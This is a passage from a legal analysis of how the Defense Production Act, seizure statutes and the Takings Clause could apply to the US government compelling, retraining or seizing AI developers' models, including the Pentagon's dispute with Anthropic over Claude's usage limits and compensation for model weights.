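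Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large company, but its executives will worry about the prison term. The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the firm to comply.

The liability shield, 50 U.S.C. § 4557, protects a firm from damages and penalties that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A supplier that delays a commercial customer's work to fill a Pentagon order can therefore use the shield as a defense if the customer sues. Together, the shield and the penalty for disobedience make it much safer to obey a doubtful order than to defy it.

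### Which powers to seize a plant survive

Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies and facilities if the need was immediate, no other source could meet it and he had exhausted all other means of getting them on fair terms. The owner was entitled to just compensation and could take 75 percent of the government's figure immediately while suing for the rest. When Title II lapsed in 1953, the Act lost its only express power to take property. If officials tried to take possession of a developer's data centres under the allocation clause, the developer would argue that Congress put allocation and requisition in separate titles, attached strict conditions to requisition and then let the requisition power expire.

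Other laws still allow seizures. The most important is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. § 3816, which Truman left unused in the steel dispute. It has no expiry date. Their conditions vary considerably:

| Law | When the president can use it | What must happen first | What the government can take or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act of 1948, § 18 | In peace or war, when national security calls for prompt delivery | A firm refuses or fails to fill an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy programmes | Any plant, mine or other facility of that firm |
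| Industrial mobilisation provision in Title 10, the code of military law | In war, or when war is imminent | A firm refuses to give a military order precedence, to make the goods or to sell them at a reasonable price | Plants that make military supplies or could readily convert to making them |
| Communications Act of 1934, § 706 | After he proclaims a war or threat of war; for radio, also another national emergency | The proclamation | Radio stations and devices, and facilities for wire communication |
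| Atomic Energy Act of 1954, § 108 | After Congress declares a war or national emergency | The nuclear regulator finds the step necessary for defence and security | Nuclear material and licensed nuclear plants |

All four require the government to pay compensation.

Section 18 is the most dangerous to an AI developer because it requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. If a company refuses an official's order, the president can "take immediate possession" of its facilities and have an agency run them. Anyone who wilfully refuses such an order also faces up to three years in prison. The Commerce Department cites both section 18 and the Defense Production Act as authority for its rules on rated orders, so a firm should find out which statute an order rests on before deciding how to respond.

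The developer would have good textual arguments. Section 18 covers "articles or materials" but, unlike the Defense Production Act, does not mention services. Most customers never receive a copy of a model like Claude. They send it questions over the internet, which looks much more like a service. The developer would add that Congress has not authorised the purchase of a general commercial model exclusively for the armed forces. The government would answer that a set of weights on a military server is an article, and that Congress has approved money for military AI. The government might well win if it ordered a version built only for the armed forces and could point to a specific appropriation for it.

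The Communications Act applies less naturally to data centres. The government could argue that a data centre is a facility for wire communication, since everything it does for customers passes over a network, but the same reasoning would cover most office buildings.

### Who has gone to court over the Act

In more than seventy years, hardly any company has challenged an order under the Defense Production Act to do work it did not want to do. Most of the litigation during the Korean War concerned price controls, and Congress assigned challenges to those controls to a special tribunal, the Emergency Court of Appeals. *Youngstown*, the major case of that war, concerned a seizure for which the government had chosen not to use the Act.

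The leading cases on compulsory work concern who pays for the consequences. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued an aircraft manufacturer that had delivered dozens of jets late during the Vietnam War. The manufacturer blamed military demand for engines and parts. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. Officials had often pressed suppliers informally instead of issuing orders. The court held that a supplier that complied could still use the Act as a defence, because the officials had the power to compel compliance.

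This was a victory for the manufacturer, but it has a drawback for a firm that wants to resist, because officials can get results with a telephone call and leave no formal order for a court to review.

The Act's liability shield gives a company a defence when it is sued, but no claim against the government for what it ends up paying. The Supreme Court established this in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). The government had used the Act to order Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military sprayed in Vietnam, from several chemical companies. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued the companies, which settled for $180 million. Hercules and another manufacturer then asked the government to reimburse their shares of the settlement and their legal costs. The Court refused, six to two, holding that the shield provides "immunity, not indemnity". It did not decide whether the shield protects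 a firm only from customers whose orders it pushes aside, as the government had argued.

The same question would arise if the government compelled a developer to supply an AI model without its usual limits and the model then helped kill the wrong people. The developer could invoke the shield against the victims' families, but it would not know whether the shield covered their claims. *Hercules* suggests that a developer that lost or settled would bear the cost unless its contract promised reimbursement.

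Businesses fared worse in the cases about meat plants. In April 2020, as Covid-19 closed slaughterhouses, Trump signed an order that gave the secretary of agriculture the Act's powers over meat and poultry processors. Workers at a Smithfield plant in Missouri had already sued over unsafe conditions. A federal judge dismissed their case a week after the order, partly because he thought federal agencies should handle the problem. Families of workers who had died in Iowa, and workers and families in Texas, sued Tyson Foods, another meat company, in state courts. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had been carrying out the government's instructions. Two federal appeals courts rejected this argument in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021) and *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), because officials had encouraged Tyson to keep its plants open but had not directed it to. The harm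 in the Iowa case had also largely occurred before Trump signed the order.

General Motors could have sued in March 2020, when President Trump ordered the government to use the Act to make the company accept ventilator contracts. But it was already preparing to build ventilators, so it complied. Most firms have had similar reasons not to sue, since the government pays for what it orders and they may want more business from it later.

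### The Sable pipeline

The most detailed recent ruling on Title I comes from a case in which the company wanted the order. Sable Offshore, a Texas oil firm, owned a pipeline on the coast near Santa Barbara that had burst in 2015 under an earlier owner. A 2020 consent decree (a court-approved settlement) let California's fire marshal decide whether the pipeline was safe to reopen, and in October 2025 he refused to approve it. On 13 March 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the Act to direct Sable to restart (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit*, 2026). Oil began flowing again that month.

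California objected in both state and federal court. In April a state judge ruled that the federal order did not cancel his court's injunction against restarting the pipeline without state approval, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2026). On 19 August, however, federal judge Stephen Wilson concluded that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the pipeline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026). He also changed the consent decree so that a federal agency would enforce it, but he fined Sable almost $1.5 million for breaking the decree.

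In the ruling, Wilson described the Act as a "significant statutory grant of authority to the executive", according to the industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy, which quotes the passage. He also rejected California's argument that the government had not put forward enough facts to justify using the Act, according to Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026). If other judges are as deferential, a developer resisting an order will struggle to prove that the government does not need its model.

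California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and environmental groups and twenty other states have filed briefs in support. In their press release, Santa Barbara Independent's *Environmental Groups Oppose Trump Administration Order Facilitating Restart of Failed Oil Pipeline* (2026), the groups complain that Wright told Sable to prioritise contracts without identifying any existing ones. They read the Act as allowing the government to rearrange a firm's work but not to exempt the firm from other laws. The point about contracts would also help a developer resisting an order under the Act, since the statute covers giving priority to "contracts or orders", not commanding a business to operate.

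The government argues that no court can review the order. Congress exempted regulations under the Defense Production Act from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but the exemption does not mention the APA's separate chapter on judicial review. If the Ninth Circuit nevertheless agreed with the government, its decision would harm other firms far more than anything in Wilson's ruling, because a developer could lose its main way of challenging an order before complying with it.

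### Claude without its contractual limits

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the new terms. He warned that he might use the Defense Production Act if it did not.

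Hegseth's threat did not specify whether he would demand the existing model on new contractual terms or require Anthropic to train the limits out of it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, treats these as separate legal questions, because Title I gives the government a much stronger legal basis for redirecting an existing product than for commissioning a new one.

If the government demanded only new terms, it would argue that Claude remains the same product, with the same weights and abilities. It could rely on its priority power, or on the allocation clause, which expressly allows the president to set conditions. Anthropic would argue that its usage limits are part of the service it sells. It offers nobody Claude without them, so the government would be asking for something Anthropic does not supply, which is a ground for refusing a rated order. The regulation also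 lets a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale.

Anthropic could also cite the second half of the liability provision, which forbids suppliers to impose different terms on government orders than on comparable private ones. It could argue that Congress wanted the government to get equal treatment, and that the Pentagon had refused it.

The allocation clause is harder for a company to challenge. Charlie Bullock, a researcher who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the clause arguably favours the government. But the Commerce Department's own rules provide for allocation only when supplies are too short for priority orders to meet defence needs, or when relying on priority orders would severely disrupt the economy. Permission to use a model for surveillance is not scarce, though computing power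 may be. The department could change its rules, but a judge might be suspicious if it did so during a dispute with one company. The government probably has the slightly better case on the text of the statute alone, but the existing regulation makes it close to even.

### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. A model that no longer refused to help with autonomous weapons would look like a new product, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the government order products that a company does not already make. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have interpreted the Act to allow this. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The major questions doctrine also supports Baker's reading, although the government would reply that Congress plainly authorised some compulsion in the Act.

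The government's best textual argument comes from the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of a "critical technology item". The government could describe retraining as a development service that Anthropic already performs whenever it builds a new version of Claude. This argument has some force because Anthropic could hardly deny that retraining models is part of its business, though it could deny ever having sold this kind of retraining to anyone.

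The government made a similar demand of Apple after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. A magistrate judge ordered the company to write software that would disable protections on the attacker's iPhone. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to support their work. Apple objected that the order would force its engineers to undermine their own product. It also argued that code is speech, so the order violated the First Amendment. The FBI then found another way into the phone and the government dropped the case, so no court ruled on either point.

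In February 2016, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn ruled for Apple in a drug case, finding that the government was asking him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The phone in that case ran older software, which Apple could bypass without writing anything new, so the burden on the company was lighter than in the California case, and lighter than it would be for a developer ordered to retrain a model.

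The comparison is useful to Anthropic, but the All Writs Act only fills gaps in the courts' procedures, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly gives the president a power to compel. A court would therefore have to decide how far that power extends, and could not simply say that Congress had granted none.

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining is compelled speech. Training a model involves choosing what it will and will not say, and Anthropic publishes a document setting out the values it wants Claude to have. An order to remove some of those values would make the company produce a model that expresses views it rejects.

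Its main authority would be *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But it also said that a platform that selects and ranks posts by its own standards is engaged in expression, much like a newspaper editor. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that simply gives users whatever they seem to want.

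Claude's training resembles the protected kind of curation, since Anthropic writes the standards. But several justices in *Moody* doubted whether that protection extends to AI. Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets a large language model decide what counts as hateful. Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised similar doubts about algorithms whose decisions even their makers cannot explain. Anthropic might reply that people choose how to train a model, even if they don't choose each answer.

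The government would probably also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools had objected to a statute that cut off federal money to universities that did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that the statute regulated what the schools did, not what they said, and that nobody would mistake a recruiter's views for the school's. People are even less likely to think that a model on a classified military network speaks for Anthropic. But the law schools only had to let recruiters in, whereas retraining a model would be closer to making the schools rewrite their courses.

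Anthropic's compelled-speech claim is therefore plausible but uncertain, and its statutory argument against forced retraining is stronger. A judge who accepted the statutory argument would not need to decide whether training a model is speech. The speech claim would matter most if Congress amended the Act to cover retraining explicitly.

### Obeying first and suing at once

Bullock expected that a company in Anthropic's position would comply under protest, to avoid prosecution, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a court can grant within days, before it considers a preliminary injunction. This approach makes sense for most suppliers, because a factory that has filled a government order can return to its other customers when it wins. But winning may not help a developer that has already handed over a retrained model, especially if the government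 has a copy of the weights, so the developer would need the restraining order before the delivery date.

Hegseth's threat could work without a strong legal case. Baker has pointed out that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because a power might be available. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. Hegseth had also called Anthropic a supply chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with ordering it to supply technology essential to national defence. The Pentagon eventually excluded the company, so Anthropic's lawsuits do not test what Title I can compel.

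## Compensation when the government takes mines, trade secrets or shares

When Congress has authorised a takeover, a developer's natural fallback is a claim for just compensation. The award would depend on what the government took and what that property was worth at the time, and the government has ways of lowering that value.

### A coal mine under government management

In May 1943, President Roosevelt ordered the secretary of the interior to take over the coal mines to avert a national miners' strike. Managers at the Pewee Coal Company's mine had to agree to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property". The government ran the mine until 12 October, and Pewee then sued for the mine's entire loss over that period, $36,128.96.

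The Court of Claims awarded Pewee $2,241.26, about 6 percent of its loss. The court attributed that part to the government, which had made the mine give workers a larger vacation allowance and refund charges such as lamp rent. Pewee accepted the result, but the government appealed, arguing that it had never taken the mine. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court found a taking, but they upheld the award by only five votes to four.

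Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, reasoned that a government that takes over a business becomes its proprietor. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the government keeps the profits and bears the losses, even if the owner would have lost more by running the business. Justice Stanley Reed cast the fifth vote but rejected this rule because it would make taxpayers cover the losses of every seized railroad and mine that had been losing money for years. He wrote that compensation measures the owner's loss, not the government's gain or loss, so the owner should recover only the losses that the government's own acts had caused. The dissenters thought Pewee had not shown any such losses, since nobody knew what a strike would have cost.

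A later court would probably follow Reed, because his vote was necessary to the result and his reasoning was narrower. Under that approach, a developer that was already losing money could not recover all its losses from the government. It would have to show which losses the takeover caused, such as the cost of a training run that officials ordered and the company would have cancelled.

The usual payment for a temporary taking is the reasonable value of the property's use, roughly a fair rent, but Pewee never asked for it. Reed doubted that anyone could calculate this for a working railroad held for an uncertain period, and noted that in the First World War the government had guaranteed earnings instead. An owner can sometimes recover more than rent on its buildings. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for its own washing, and the Supreme Court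 held that the company could also claim for the customers it lost. A developer shut out of its own data centres for a year could cite that case.

### Information as property

Officials can take information without depriving its owner of a copy, which makes it harder to say what the owner has lost. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data before it could sell a pesticide. It had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data. In 1978, Congress amended the law to let the agency use one company's data to assess a competitor's product and disclose much of the data to the public.

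The Constitution protects property but does not define it, so courts look to other law, usually that of a state. Missouri law treated trade secrets as property and defined them as information that a business used and that gave it an advantage over competitors who did not have it. The Court noted that a company can sell such a secret or place it in a trust, and held that the Fifth Amendment protects it. But an owner who publishes the information, or gives it to people with no duty to keep it confidential, no longer has a property right in it that the government could take.

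Whether the agency had to pay then depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

| Date of submission | What the pesticide law provided at the time | Would disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about how the agency could use or disclose the data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency could not disclose trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without consent | Yes, unless arbitration gave Monsanto full compensation |
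| From 1 October 1978 | Detailed rules allowing later use and disclosure | No |

The Court asked whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation, backed by investment, that its data would stay secret. Monsanto could not have had one for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the rules and handed over the data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. Prior notice therefore defeats a claim for compensation, as long as the conditions attached to the permission are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

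The ruling on the years before 1972 is harsher on the company, because a criminal statute already barred officials from disclosing trade secrets without legal authority. The majority thought that a company in a closely regulated industry should have foreseen that the government might change its mind. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed because she could not see why a promise of secrecy in the pesticide law should create a stronger expectation than a general criminal statute.

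The Court did reject the government's argument that the federal scheme overrode any property rights Missouri had created, because that would leave the Takings Clause with no force. Congress can warn companies before they hand over their trade secrets, but it can't abolish their property rights afterwards without owing compensation.

### Model weights

Model weights fit the definition of a trade secret well. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secrecy is often the only intellectual property protection an AI company has. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, which may include a new model architecture. A developer gives up the secret by publishing its weights, but not by only letting customers send questions to its model. Competitors can still use the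 answers to train a cheaper imitation, which may reduce the secret's value.

AI companies have begun to make takings claims. In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that these disclosures threatened any trade secret, and the company appealed. A developer forced to hand over its model weights would not have this problem, because the weights are a specific trade secret.

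Prior notice is the greater danger to a developer's claim for compensation. Suppose Congress required anyone deploying a model above a certain capability to deposit a copy with a government laboratory, and allowed the laboratory to use it for national defence. A developer that deposited a model after the law took effect would be in the same position as Monsanto was with the data it submitted after 1978. *Monsanto* would help the government much less if it demanded a model trained before the law and never submitted to anyone.

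*Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order invites developers to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before release. A developer that takes part should first get a written confidentiality promise signed by someone with authority to bind the agency. Without one, the government could cite the ruling on Monsanto's earliest data to argue that it owes no compensation.

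It is less clear how much the government would owe if it copied the weights and kept the copy secret. The Court wrote that an owner loses its property in a secret once others are allowed to use it, even if the information is still useful to the owner. On that reasoning, a copy in a government laboratory could be a taking. But the Court also said that a secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, and the developer would keep that advantage if no competitor saw the weights. The developer might therefore prove a taking but collect little more than a licence fee.

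According to Musser, courts have struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets only once, when a federal appeals court in Boston rejected a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. The law gave the companies no way to claim compensation. Federal statutes are less vulnerable to that objection because owners can seek compensation under the Tucker Act unless Congress has clearly withdrawn that option. For this reason, the Supreme Court overturned an injunction that Monsanto had won in the district court.

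Patents fall under a separate statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, which lets the government use a patented invention without the owner's permission and limits the owner to suing for "reasonable and entire compensation". The statute also covers a contractor that uses the invention for the government with its consent, so the owner cannot get an injunction against either. A similar provision covers copyrighted work, which would include the training code a developer's engineers write. Neither provision covers trade secrets, so a developer could claim a royalty under § 1498 for any patented training methods but would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment for its model weights. Patent owners have good reason to prefer the statute, because courts have disagreed about whether the Fifth Amendment protects patents at all.

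### Raisins

The strongest precedent for an owner whose property the government has actually taken is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support raisin prices, a federal programme made growers give up part of their crop in some years without payment. The share was 47 percent in 2002–03 and 30 percent the next year. The Horne family, who grew and packed raisins in California, refused and turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

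Eight justices agreed that the programme took the raisins. When the government regulates how people use property, courts weigh the economic effect, the owner's expectations and the character of the action, and owners usually lose. But if the government acquires the property itself, it has to pay regardless of those factors. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that a limit on production might cost a grower as much as giving up part of the crop, but wrote that the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends.

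The government also pointed out that growers received any profit left over after it sold the raisins and paid its expenses. The Court held that this could reduce the compensation due but did not mean there was no taking. It also held that the government could not require growers to surrender some raisins as a condition of selling the rest. The government had relied on *Monsanto*, but Roberts said that case concerned a valuable benefit, a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, whereas selling produce is an ordinary use of one's own property.

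A developer would say that a law demanding its weights as a condition of staying in business treats them like the raisins in Horne, whereas Monsanto had handed over only test results about its product. The government would say that a model able to attack a power grid is much more like a pesticide. I suspect most judges would find the pesticide comparison easier to accept, at least for a duty to share safety data, though it is less convincing as a reason to confiscate the model.

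The Hornes could raise the taking as a defence without first paying the fine and suing to get it back, because the agricultural statute barred them from seeking compensation under the Tucker Act. A developer fined for refusing to surrender its model weights could try the same defence, but only if Congress had also barred it from seeking compensation under that Act.

### Half the shares of an AI company

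Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would test how far *Horne* reaches. Sanders announced the plan around the beginning of June 2026. According to Buntz, it would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI firms, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the "collective knowledge of humanity", mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth.

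Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that Sanders's plan is plain confiscation. Stock is private property, and taking half of it is still a taking. The Supreme Court once found a taking where a New York landlord had to accept a cable box on a small part of her roof. Somin argues that calling the plan a tax doesn't change this, especially since Sanders wants the shares partly for the control they would give the government. If the label were enough, he says, officials could take a house by calling it a tax payable in land-use rights. He thinks people whose work the companies used unlawfully should sue for damages, since expropriation would give the money to the government instead of them.

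There is some support for calling it a tax. The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that taxes are not takings, and *Horne* did not overrule *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), which upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers could pay with 10 percent of their marketable shells or the equivalent in money. Roberts distinguished *Leonard* because wild oysters belonged to the state, which was charging packers for taking them.

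Sanders argues, much as Maryland did, that the companies took something that was not theirs and that the public is asking for its share. But the books, songs and computer code that make up his "collective knowledge" do not belong to the federal government as the oysters belonged to Maryland. Many have private owners, and anyone may use the rest. The oyster packers could also pay in cash. A tax that Sanders's companies could pay in either cash or stock would be easier to defend, because the government would be demanding a sum of money rather than particular property. It would still face another objection, because a tax on owning a company's stock may well be a direct tax, which the Constitution requires to be divided among the states by population.

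The companies might satisfy the tax by issuing new shares to the government. A shareholder with a tenth of the company would then own a twentieth and receive nothing for the difference, though the government might argue that it had taken nothing because no shareholder handed over any shares. *Horne* concerned physical goods, but Roberts also quoted an 1882 decision that the government could not appropriate a patent without paying. I think Somin is probably right about the plan as Sanders announced it, but Somin's argument is much weaker against a government that bargains for shares by offering subsidies or threatening regulation.

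### Public use

The Takings Clause allows the government to take property only for "public use". If a takeover fails that test, paying the owner does not make it legal, and the owner can ask a court to stop it. Companies rarely succeed with this argument. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a development plan to revive its economy, even though private businesses would use much of the land. The dissenters warned that the government could now condemn nearly any real property.

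The Supreme Court had already applied the same approach to information in *Monsanto*. Competitors gained most from the rule allowing the EPA to use Monsanto's data, but the Court found a public use because Congress wanted to avoid duplicated research and get new products to customers sooner. A court would almost certainly accept national security as a public use if the government took model weights.

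Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote the *Kelo* majority needed, wrote that the Constitution still forbids transfers meant to benefit favoured private parties when the public benefit is only incidental or a pretext. If officials seized one developer's model and gave it to a rival whose owner was close to the president, the developer's challenge would start with Kennedy's opinion. The developer would need good evidence of favouritism, because the government could easily say that the rival was the best contractor for the work.

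### Property the government treats as dangerous

The government has a better chance of avoiding payment if it shows that the property was dangerous. Owners have no right to use their property in a way that harms the public, so a state that stops a nuisance is not taking anything they had. In an emergency, officials can even destroy property that has done no harm yet. The traditional example is a house pulled down to stop a fire. The Supreme Court has cited a lord mayor of London who refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down in 1666 because he feared their owners would sue him, and half the city burned.

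*United States v. Caltex* (1952) concerned oil terminals in Manila. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached, the US Army requisitioned the terminals and blew up the essential parts. After the war it paid the oil companies for the fuel and transport equipment it had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the government owed nothing more, because the terminals had become a potential weapon for the enemy and the Army had destroyed them rather than appropriating them for later use. Justice William Douglas, in dissent, thought the public should pay whenever the government sacrifices one person's property to win a war.

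The defence can work even when neither the owner nor the property poses a danger. AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler, had agreed to sell $150,826.26 worth of medicines to a pharmacy that the government was investigating. Prosecutors seized the drugs as evidence, never used them in court and kept them until they had expired. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, found no compensable taking because the government had seized the drugs to enforce the law, not for public use under the Takings Clause. A frontier model can also lose much of its value in government custody as competitors release better ones.

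A capability trigger strengthens the government's defence that it removed a hazard, because it produces an official finding, before the takeover, that the model is dangerous. The government could then show a judge test results instead of a hypothetical threat. The argument would resemble the one for soldiers who destroyed a factory in Cuba because they thought it harboured a contagious disease. The law creating the trigger would also give notice to anyone who trained a model after Congress passed it.

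But *Caltex* protects a government that destroys something, and a government that seizes a powerful model will often want to use it. The developer would have a weak claim if officials deleted the weights. If they instead used the model to find flaws in foreign computer systems, they would have appropriated it for later use, which the Court said the Army had not done. A government could also lock the weights away for safety and start using them six months later. The developer should then argue that a taking began no later than the day of first use, though it would need a way to find out when that was.

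The hazard defence therefore depends a good deal on how the statute words the trigger for seizure. Ordering the seizure of models too dangerous for anyone to run supports the defence, but ordering the seizure of models with "decisive strategic value" is close to an admission that the government wants the property for itself.

### A worked example

Suppose buyers value Larkfield, an invented developer, at $100 billion, with $60 billion of that for its newest model and $40 billion for everything else. They expect the model to earn money evenly for three years before competitors overtake it, so a fair rent for one year, ignoring interest, is $20 billion. A government laboratory then finds that the model can break into a power grid's control systems, and officials ban its deployment under a valid law. Larkfield can still use the model for research, and the ban may end, so a buyer would now pay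 $6 billion for the weights.

If the government then took the company or the weights, the award would depend on the baseline:

| Baseline for the valuation | Whole company | Weights, permanently | Weights, for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capability trigger | $100 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| After a lawful ban on deployment | $46 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Larkfield has no right to keep the model | $40 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

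Under *Horne*, compensation is normally the market value at the time of the taking. If the ban had been in force for a year before the seizure, the government would have a strong case for the middle row. It probably would not owe Larkfield anything for the ban itself. In the Federal Circuit's *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States*, an egg producer got no compensation for about two years of federal restrictions on selling some of its eggs. The Supreme Court has said that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new regulation may make their property worthless.

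A government that wanted Larkfield cheaply would therefore ban the model first and seize the company later, saving $54 billion. Larkfield would answer that the ban and the seizure were a single project. When courts set compensation, they generally exclude changes in value that the taking causes. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to count a rise in land prices that came from speculation about what the government would pay, and in a 1961 case involving a Virginia power company it applied the same principle to a fall in value. Larkfield would have a good claim to the amount in the top row if one finding triggered both the ban and the seizure on the same day, but a much weaker claim if Congress had banned all such models and left seizure to a separate decision.

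The government might also argue, without imposing a ban, that it could have imposed one. *Horne* makes that argument harder, because Roberts rejected the government's request to value the raisins at what they would have been worth without the price-support programme. Three of the justices who agreed that there had been a taking wanted a lower court to consider whether the programme had raised the price of the Hornes' remaining raisins enough to compensate them. A future court might be more willing to consider a ban that officials were plainly about to impose, since a well-informed buyer would take that risk into account.

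The military's strong desire for the model would not raise any of the figures. Even if the Pentagon thought the weights were worth $200 billion to it, Larkfield would receive compensation only for its own loss.

If the government ran the company for a year, Larkfield could have a smaller additional claim for operating losses. Suppose it lost $5 billion under government managers and would have lost $4 billion under its own. Under Black's opinion in *Pewee Coal*, the government would bear the full $5 billion, while under Reed's, Larkfield would recover $1 billion if it could prove that the government caused the difference. Larkfield could not simply add the $5 billion to a full year's rent, because a court would try not to compensate it twice for the same loss.

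The one-year figure also assumes that Larkfield gets its secret back. If officials return the weights but keep a copy, or let a competitor's engineers study them, the company has lost something permanently and should ask for a share of the $60 billion as well as the rent.

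## AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: takeovers that firms accepted

In September 2008, the boards of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the insurer American International Group (AIG), three of the largest financial companies in the United States, accepted the government's takeover terms within ten days of one another. Shareholders sued because the companies did not. But a company's right to sue does not usually belong to its shareholders, and courts decided most of the cases on that basis.

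### The AIG loan

AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. As those securities fell in value, its trading partners demanded more collateral than it could raise. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion at about 12 percent interest. In return it wanted 79.9 percent of the company. With a few hours to decide and bankruptcy as the only alternative, the directors accepted.

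The Federal Reserve relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows it to make emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2011 Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the United States for $25 billion. Its most successful argument was illegal exaction, which, unlike a takings claim, requires proof that the government obtained someone's money or property without legal authority to demand it.

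Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for Starr in June 2015, after hearing testimony from Ben Bernanke, Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who had helped manage the crisis. He held that section 13(3) let the Federal Reserve charge interest on a loan but not take ownership of the borrower. He rejected the government's defense that AIG had agreed, because officials had held all the bargaining power and a company cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld.

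Wheeler then awarded Starr nothing. He reasoned that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have owned "100 percent of nothing". The government's profit of about $22.7 billion on the rescue troubled him, but he applied the same principle as Justice Reed in the coal mine case, that an owner recovers its own loss and not the government's gain. Starr would have done much better if Wheeler had compared the deal with a loan at interest and no demand for shares, but nobody could show that the Federal Reserve would have made such a loan.

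### Who owned AIG's claim

Both sides appealed, and in 2017 the Federal Circuit threw out even the ruling that the government had acted illegally. It held that Starr had no standing, or right to bring this claim, because the claim belonged to AIG. It did so without saying that Wheeler had misread the Federal Reserve Act.

The court relied largely on the law of Delaware, where AIG is incorporated. Delaware courts ask who suffered the harm and who would receive the money if the suit succeeded. When a company issues new shares for too little, the company is underpaid, and each shareholder's stake shrinks only as a consequence. Delaware then had an exception for cases in which a controlling shareholder enlarged its own stake at the expense of the others. The Federal Circuit found that the exception did not apply because the government had not controlled AIG when the board agreed to the terms.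 Delaware's supreme court abolished the exception in 2021, so a shareholder in Starr's position could no longer invoke it.

A shareholder can sometimes sue on a company's behalf in a derivative suit, with any damages going to the company. The shareholder must usually ask the board to sue first, as Starr did. In January 2013 AIG's directors considered the request amid public anger that a rescued company might sue its rescuer, and they refused. Wheeler dismissed the derivative claims that year because the refusal was the board's business decision. AIG was the only party entitled to bring the claim, and Wheeler found it valid more than two years after the board refused.

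### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship

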